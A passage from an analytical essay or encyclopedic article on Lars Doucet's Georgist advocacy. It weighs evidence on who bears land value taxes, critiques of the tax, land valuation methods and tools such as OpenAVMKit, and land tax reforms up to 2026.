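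Doucet also checked fourteen other papers. He classed only one as clearly opposed and one as mixed, and called the evidence for full capitalization "really strong". His summary made the research sound more settled than it was. Some of the papers he counted as support were about construction or ordinary property taxes, and Høj and colleagues wrote that earlier studies disagreed on how much of a tax ends up in prices. The most direct support for his claim about tenants was a 2003 paper by Buettner, which found that land taxes lowered land values and left monthly rents unchanged.

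Three years after Doucet's essay, Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about the same Danish reform in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*. They compared adjacent municipalities and tracked repeat sales of the same homes, using tax data up to 2019, and found almost no effect on prices. Full capitalization would fit their results only if buyers discounted future taxes at 8 percent or more, well above the usual estimates. They concluded that tenants and future buyers share the burden.

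One explanation they offered is that the most common forms of Danish rent control let landlords add tax increases to the rent, but they had no direct evidence that rents rose. Rent control does not obviously explain why people buying a house to live in would ignore a higher tax on it. Høj and colleagues had mentioned short-sighted buyers as a possible reason for incomplete capitalization, which might explain these purchases better.

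Doucet had called the earlier Danish paper a "capstone" that put lingering doubts to rest. The newer study revives those doubts, and it uses closer comparisons and covers a longer period. It does not show that landlords could pass the tax on in a city without rent control. Nielsson and colleagues also found that higher land taxes did not discourage building, which supports George. But the taxes did not get empty plots built on sooner either, which counts against the hope that a higher tax will push owners of empty plots to build. The Danish increases averaged only about a third of a percentage point of land value, so they are a weak test of a tax that takes most of the rent.

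### The book

Doucet expanded the review and the essays into *Land is a Big Deal* (2022), a 306-page paperback that Shack Simple Press published on 15 October. Readers of the blog already knew most of the argument. A summary on the advocacy site Progress.org, also titled *Land is a Big Deal*, lists one part for the review, one for each of the three essays, and a closing chapter on what Georgists should do next. The chapter's proposals include looser zoning and public records of property sales. According to the summary, Doucet left case studies of Detroit, England and Norway for later editions. Their absence is a significant gap because critics of the review had wanted to know whether Georgism works in practice.

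The endorsers of *Land is a Big Deal* included Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, the economics writer Noah Smith and the urbanist Richard Florida. Alexander also endorsed it, though he was not impartial, having published the original essays. Buterin's support surprised Doucet, a public sceptic of cryptocurrency who had argued with some of its supporters.

*The worth of land value tax*, Saurabh Modi's review for India's Business Standard, praised the book's clarity and called its claims "bold and verifiable". Modi noted that readers would have to work out figures for India themselves. He repeated, without questioning it, the claim that landlords cannot pass the tax on. Jeremy Neiman credited the book with helping to revive Georgism, in a review that the Georgist group Common Ground USA excerpted in *Land is a Big Deal by Lars Doucet*. Both reviews were favourable,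 though the group that excerpted Neiman's already agreed with Doucet.

### The incentive to discover

In *An entrepreneurial critique of Georgism*, the economists Gochenour and Caplan (2013) disputed the idea that a land tax has no effect on behaviour. They argued that somebody has to find out what land is good for, and that the tax removes the reward for doing so. Bryan Caplan had earlier given the example on Econlib (2012) of a company that can spend $900,000 to find oil worth $1 million after the cost of extraction. Without the tax, it makes $100,000. With a 99 percent tax, it keeps only $10,000 of the $1 million and loses $890,000 overall, so it doesn't search. Caplan thought the same applied to a developer who notices that a site would suit new housing or a Chinese restaurant.

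In *Reply to the Caplan and Gochenour critique of Georgism* (2014), Fred Foldvary answered that discovering a resource is not the same as producing it. This defends George's definition of land, but it does not give the oil company a reason to search. Doucet told Patel that the criticism applied only to a tax of 100 percent, and that even the most extreme Georgists he knew wanted 85. But with Caplan's numbers, a company taxed at 85 percent spends $900,000 and keeps only $150,000, and any rate above 10 percent makes the search a loss.

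Doucet's other, better reply was that Norway taxes oil heavily but helps pay for exploration, so companies still look for it. If the government covers the $900,000, it can take most of the oil's value without discouraging exploration. In the comments on Caplan's post, Zachary Gochenour agreed that deducting search costs would help but said that people search for many things besides natural resources.

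The restaurant is a weaker example than the oil well. If an assessor values a plot by what similar plots nearby sell for, the person who thinks of a more profitable use for it keeps the extra profit. City land also gets most of its value from the people and businesses around it, and no single owner had to discover that value. The objection is therefore most serious for minerals. Doucet pointed out that buyers of land in Texas usually do not get the mineral rights anyway, so a government could treat land and mineral rights separately.

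Gochenour and Caplan also worried that even a gradual land tax might make owners fear that the government would take more later. Caplan drew a comparison with Idi Amin, who expelled about 60,000 Indians from Uganda and seized their land. That is far more extreme than a change in property tax, but owners have some reason to expect further increases when supporters of a modest land tax openly hope to raise it.

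### Losses to existing owners

George opposed compensating landowners. He thought buying them out would be unjust, since nobody had made the land. Doucet was more concerned about people who had bought land in good faith. He cited the economist Gordon Tullock's "transitional gains trap", using New York taxi licences as his example. The first holders got them cheaply and made large profits. Later drivers paid full price, so they would bear the loss if the city abolished the licences. Similarly, someone who borrowed $160,000 to buy the $200,000 site would owe four times what it was worth after the tax.

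Doucet proposed starting by taxing land more and buildings less while collecting the same total, and paying a modest dividend. Governments could then raise the land tax over several years as they cut income and sales taxes. He conceded that an overnight change would shock banks that had lent against land, but thought nobody could make the change that quickly. For people with valuable homes and little income, he suggested deferring the tax until they sold or died. His example in the review was Carl Fredricksen, the widower in Pixar's film *Up* who refuses to sell his house to developers.

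Deferral would let Fredricksen stay in the home, but the unpaid tax would build up as a debt against the property. Gradual change would also protect owners only partly, because buyers anticipate future taxes. In the Danish data that Doucet relied on, prices began to diverge after the government announced the reform, more than two years before the new rates took effect. If a government credibly announced today that the 80 percent tax would begin in ten years, the $200,000 site would immediately fall to about $102,000. The owner would lose less than under an immediate tax, but still nearly half the site's value. Lower taxes on buildings and income could offset some of this loss, most easily for people with large houses on cheap land.

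How much owners lose also depends on who bears the tax, which is unsettled. If Høj and colleagues are right, the people who own land when the tax is announced bear all of it. If Nielsson and colleagues are right, those owners lose much less, and tenants and later buyers pay the rest.

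## Land valuation and the campaign for land value tax, 2021 to 2026

A land value tax requires a value for the land under every building, although land and buildings usually sell together. In *Does Georgism Work, Part 3*, the last of his essays for Astral Codex Ten in December 2021, Doucet asked whether assessors can separate the two. Georgists and their critics accept the same equation:

total value = land value + value of improvements

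A property's sale price covers both the land and the building. An assessor who estimates the value of one can subtract it from the price to get the value of the other, which appraisers call the residual. Suppose a house sells for $300,000 and the assessor values the building at $180,000, leaving $120,000 for the land. If the building is worth only $150,000, the assessor has undervalued the land by $30,000, or a fifth. Ted Gwartney, a retired assessor and committed Georgist whose five-week course Doucet took, preferred to estimate the land first and treat the building as the residual. He argued that location accounts for nearly all of a site's value, while a building's value also depends on details such as hail damage or a new bathroom.

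Mass appraisal means valuing all the properties in an area at once by a common method. Gwartney told Doucet that British Columbia had revalued all its property every year since 1975, with a staff of about 690. The province now has five million people. Doucet was fairly confident that computers could keep the cost of mass appraisal down, but less sure that they could value land accurately.

His best evidence came from Berlin, which keeps good records of property sales. Experts there draw up a map of land values by traditional methods, and Kolbe, Schulz, Wersing and Werwatz (2019) compared statistical estimates with it. Their kernel regression uses only sales of vacant plots and of buildings fit for demolition. It estimates land value elsewhere as an average of those sales, with the nearest weighted most heavily. The estimates had a correlation of 0.704 with the experts' map, but the method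 produced none for the city centre.

A semiparametric method did better, with a correlation of 0.845, and could also use sales of ordinary buildings. It assumes that next-door properties have the same location value, so any difference in their prices must come from the buildings. After estimating how much the buildings' features add to the price, the model subtracts that amount to get the value of the location.

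Doucet mistakenly read these results as a margin of error of about 15 percent. Correlation measures whether two sets of figures rise and fall together, not how close they are. A model that valued every plot at half the experts' figure would have a correlation of 1. Doucet also wanted to see the estimates compared with actual sales, because if the experts were wrong, a model that agreed with them would be cheaper but no more accurate.

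Valuation errors matter more when the tax is high. Under the 85 percent tax that many Georgists favour, an owner whose land is overvalued by 15 percent pays 97.75 percent of its true rent. If the land is overvalued by more than about 18 percent, the owner owes more than it earns. Doucet thought this unlikely, because all the evidence he had seen suggested that assessors undervalue land. At a 50 percent rate, assessors could value a site at twice its true worth before the tax took all its rent. He concluded that accurate valuation was "quite plausible but not a slam dunk".

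He also wanted somebody to try all the main methods on the same data. The Welsh Government published research along these lines in March 2026. Bangor University's *Testing land valuation methods* (2026) reported that all three types of model could divide a property's value between land and structure. The models produced a similar pattern of land values across Wales, but at different levels. That may be good enough for a tax on land alone, because if every estimate is too low by the same proportion, the government can raise the rate without changing any owner's share of the bill. Errors in the levels matter more for a split-rate property tax, which charges a higher rate on land than on buildings, because each owner's share also depends on how much of the property's value the model attributes to land.

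Bangor University added that nobody can prove a particular division of a property's value between land and structure correct, because the market rarely reveals the price of land alone. In a companion report, Tesseract Academy's *Testing land valuation methods* (2026), the only fully transparent model that separated land from structure by fixed rules predicted prices less accurately than giving every property the average value. Its typical error was over 100 percent.

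### The Philadelphia project and ValueBase

Doucet soon had a chance to test his conclusion when Alexander's ACX Grants program awarded him and Will Jarvis $55,000 for automated land valuation, according to Scene Wiki. Doucet described the plan in a Manifold question, *What will be the outcome of my ACX grant*, as an open-source model of Philadelphia built on open data. He and Jarvis would check its predictions against later sales of property and land, which would be a better test than agreement with experts. Gwartney was one of their advisers.

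Traders gave the project a 33 percent chance of predicting both land and property values accurately, and a 28 percent chance of doing no better than the city's existing assessments. Doucet moved the closing date from the end of 2022 to March 2023, but the question was still unresolved in May 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* counted the grant as a success that year because it had led to a company, but gave no result for Philadelphia.

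Doucet's startup, ValueBase, helps governments introduce land value taxes. It was probably the same firm as Geo Land Solutions, his employer in December 2022, because Doucet had said that Sam Altman's fund was Geo Land Solutions' lead investor, and Patel later introduced Altman as the lead investor in ValueBase. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 290*, Alexander wrote that the founders said they were working with a major American city and a foreign country, which they could not yet name. They were seeking at least a million dollars more. By 2025 the company was worth $14 million, according to Astral Codex Ten, and its investors included Nat Friedman.

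Jarvis stayed on as chief executive when Doucet left to work on advocacy at the Center for Land Economics, which received a later ACX grant. Doucet and Greg Miller, a former analyst at the federal housing department, took over from Joe Caissie there. They told Alexander that land valuation was the main obstacle to implementing a land value tax.

### OpenAVMKit and the city studies

The Center addresses that obstacle with OpenAVMKit, a free, open-source toolkit for building automated valuation models, which use statistics to estimate property values from sales and other data. Like Doucet's Haxe tools, it saves other people from repeating the same work. A user puts a county's property and sales records into a standard format, so the same code can handle records from different places. The toolkit cleans the records and adds public data. The user then fits a model and compares its estimates with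 sale prices. In an early demonstration, the developers modelled single-family homes in Guilford County, North Carolina, and compared the results with the county assessor's values.

Assessors call such a comparison a ratio study, because it divides each assessment by the sale price. Three invented houses show how it works:

| Assessment | Sale price | Ratio | Distance from the median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
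| $90,000 | $100,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | 1.0 | 0 |
| $360,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The median ratio is 1.0, and the average distance from it is 0.1. The coefficient of dispersion is the average distance divided by the median, multiplied by 100, which here is 10. A lower coefficient means that the assessor treats owners more consistently, but the assessments can still be wrong. Halving all three assessments would halve both the median and the average distance, leaving the coefficient at 10, so an assessor also has to check the median.

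Neither figure measures how accurately a model divides a property's value between land and building. Suppose one model values a $300,000 property as $100,000 of land and $200,000 of building, and another reverses the two. Both have a ratio of 1.0, but under a tax on land alone the owner would pay twice as much with the second model. Sales of vacant plots test the division more directly where there are enough of them. OpenAVMKit makes valuations easier to check, but it cannot remove the difficulty that Bangor University described.

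The Center also calculates how tax reforms would change people's bills. In Spokane, Washington, it studied a partial exemption for buildings, which would have much the same effect as a split rate while complying with the state's constitution. For example, if a town had only two properties, a $300,000 house on a $100,000 site and a parking lot on another $100,000 site, a 1 percent property tax would bring in $5,000, of which the homeowner would pay $4,000. If the town exempted half the value of buildings, it would have to raise the rate to about 1.43 percent to collect the same total. The homeowner's bill would fall to about $3,570, and the parking lot's would rise from $1,000 to about $1,430.

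The Center for Land Economics estimates that in Spokane, the median single-family homeowner would save about 4 percent, while taxes on vacant land and surface parking lots would more than double. These estimates depend on the land values used. The Center had told Alexander that assessors in Maryland systematically undervalued vacant land. If Spokane's assessors do the same, owners of vacant land would face even larger increases once the city corrected its valuations.

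The calculation shows who would pay, but not whether anyone would build more. In the Danish study discussed earlier, Nielsson and colleagues found that higher land taxes did not lead owners to build on empty plots sooner. That result may not apply to Spokane, because the city would also cut the tax on new buildings.

In a San Francisco Chronicle article, Miller and Doucet proposed a land tax as an alternative to a wealth tax on billionaires. In its summary of their argument, the Center for Land Economics says that a 0.2 percent tax on California's $8.14 trillion of land would raise $20 billion. At that rate, the tax would raise about $16.3 billion. Raising $20 billion would take a rate of 0.246 percent, and the most likely explanation for the error is that someone rounded this down to one decimal place. The mistake barely weakens the case for the tax, since a rate of a quarter of a percent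 is still low.

### Watling and the British land taxes

Samuel Watling had drawn a much gloomier lesson from history in *The failure of the land value tax* (Works in Progress, 2025). In 1910 Britain's Liberal government introduced taxes on undeveloped land and on increases in land value. Watling wrote, in a passage that Marginal Revolution quoted in a 2025 post of the same title, that bad drafting turned the taxes into a tax on builders' profits and that the building industry crashed. David Lloyd George, who had introduced the taxes as chancellor, repealed them as prime minister.

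Watling also argued that assessors could not establish what "land value" meant, that the question got stuck in the courts, and that administration cost four times what the taxes raised. He called a pure land value tax "chimerical" and said that no country had implemented one successfully. He pointed out that most of the supposed examples, including Australia and Taiwan, exempt farmland and owner-occupied homes.

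Doucet replied in May 2026 with *Contra Watling on "The failure of the land value tax"*, published on the Center's blog. He agreed that the British taxes had failed but objected to generalising from them. His main counterexample was Qingdao, a German colony in China, which taxed land at 6 percent from 1898 to 1914 and did not tax buildings or incomes. Officials divided the territory into zones, gave each one a land value per unit of area and updated the figures every few years. Doucet thought such rough values could work because treating similar neighbouring plots alike matters more in a tax than precision.

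He also described the Somers system, which dozens of American cities used between 1896 and at least 1947. Residents argued over local land values at public meetings until they agreed, and an official then wrote the results on a map, so the disputes came before the valuation instead of after it. In South Korea, appraisers value about 500,000 standard plots, usually with two independent appraisals each, and local governments use these values to estimate the rest. South Korea, which has no land value tax, completes this process in five months every year.

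These examples are good evidence that governments can administer separate land values, but weaker evidence that the values were accurate, for the reasons Bangor University gave. Qingdao also counts against Watling's "never", but it was a small colony whose rulers could impose what they liked. Doucet anticipated this objection and pointed to the Somers system, which had worked in large cities for fifty years. However, many of those cities used it for ordinary property taxes, where a mistake in dividing value between land and buildings costs the owner much less than it would under a land value tax.

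Doucet used Houston as evidence of the tax's effects. From about 1912 the city taxed land on 75 percent of its value and buildings on 25 percent. Rents fell by 20 percent and building rose by 51 percent in the first year. A Texas court later ended the experiment. Much of the evidence comes from J. J. Pastoriza, the commissioner who introduced the policy, although Doucet cited a second account that supports him. The figures compare Houston only with its own past, so they cannot separate the effects of the tax from those of other changes in the city. Doucet had criticised Watling for relying on a single short-lived example from a century ago, and conceded that Watling could make the same criticism of his use of Houston.

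A better reason not to generalise from Britain is that part of its scheme taxed increases in value, which magnifies valuation errors. If a site rises from £100 to £110, an assessor who overvalues it by 5 percent at the later date records a gain of £15.50 instead of £10, so the owner pays 55 percent too much. Under the annual tax on the whole value that Doucet advocates, the same error adds only 5 percent to the bill.

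### The 2026 laws and Doucet's change of mind

In April 2026 Virginia and Kentucky passed laws that let cities adopt split-rate property taxes. Tax bills will not change until a city sets the new rates. Doucet called the two states the year's "big winners" in *Does Georgism Work? Five Years Later*, which Astral Codex Ten published on 24 September.

It is unclear how much the Center contributed to these laws. In its 2025 report to Alexander, it said it was only monitoring the effort in Virginia, and it did not mention Kentucky. It was working much harder in Maryland, where one bill would have let Baltimore tax land value within a mile of its rail lines, an area with half the city's land value. That bill passed the state senate, but the session ended before it could become law. Alexander said the Georgists he had funded were partly responsible for bills in a handful of states, but he warned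 that lobbyists may simply be better than scientists at sounding successful.

By November, supporters had other gains to report. Stephen Hoskins of the Progress and Poverty Institute, a Georgist group, counted New York, Seattle and Louisville among the year's wins. In *Opportunity for Land Value Tax in New Zealand*, Hoskins (2026) added that a party campaigning for a land value tax had been elected to New Zealand's parliament. The Center attended YIMBYtown, the annual conference of Americans who want more housing built, for the first time as an organisation. In *Reflections on YIMBYtown 2026*, Jeff Fong (2026) wrote that people there called land value tax the conference's "sexiest topic". The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group outside the Georgist movement, was more reserved, concluding in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Land Value Taxes* that a progressive version is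 possible but depends on careful design.

In his September essay, Doucet suggested that artificial intelligence might strengthen the case for a land value tax, because people who had grown rich from AI were bidding up land prices in San Francisco and Seoul. Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had long supported such a tax, and Doucet described South Korea's president as friendly to the idea, but Doucet did not know how far either leader would go. The German state of Baden-Württemberg had introduced a land value tax in 2025, at a rate he called quite low.

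The main mistake Doucet admitted was thinking that advocates must win over the public and the experts before starting the dull work of implementation. He now believed that this work comes first and helps to change people's minds. He listed winning online arguments under the heading "Overrated" and recalled trying to answer every objection to his 2021 essays, sometimes in threads dozens of replies long.

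The new laws fit this view, but they support it only weakly until cities use them and voters can see the results. Doucet may also be underrating his own essays. They brought him the readers, the first grant and the introduction to government officials that made the practical work possible. Only four months earlier, he had thought Watling's article worth a long reply.
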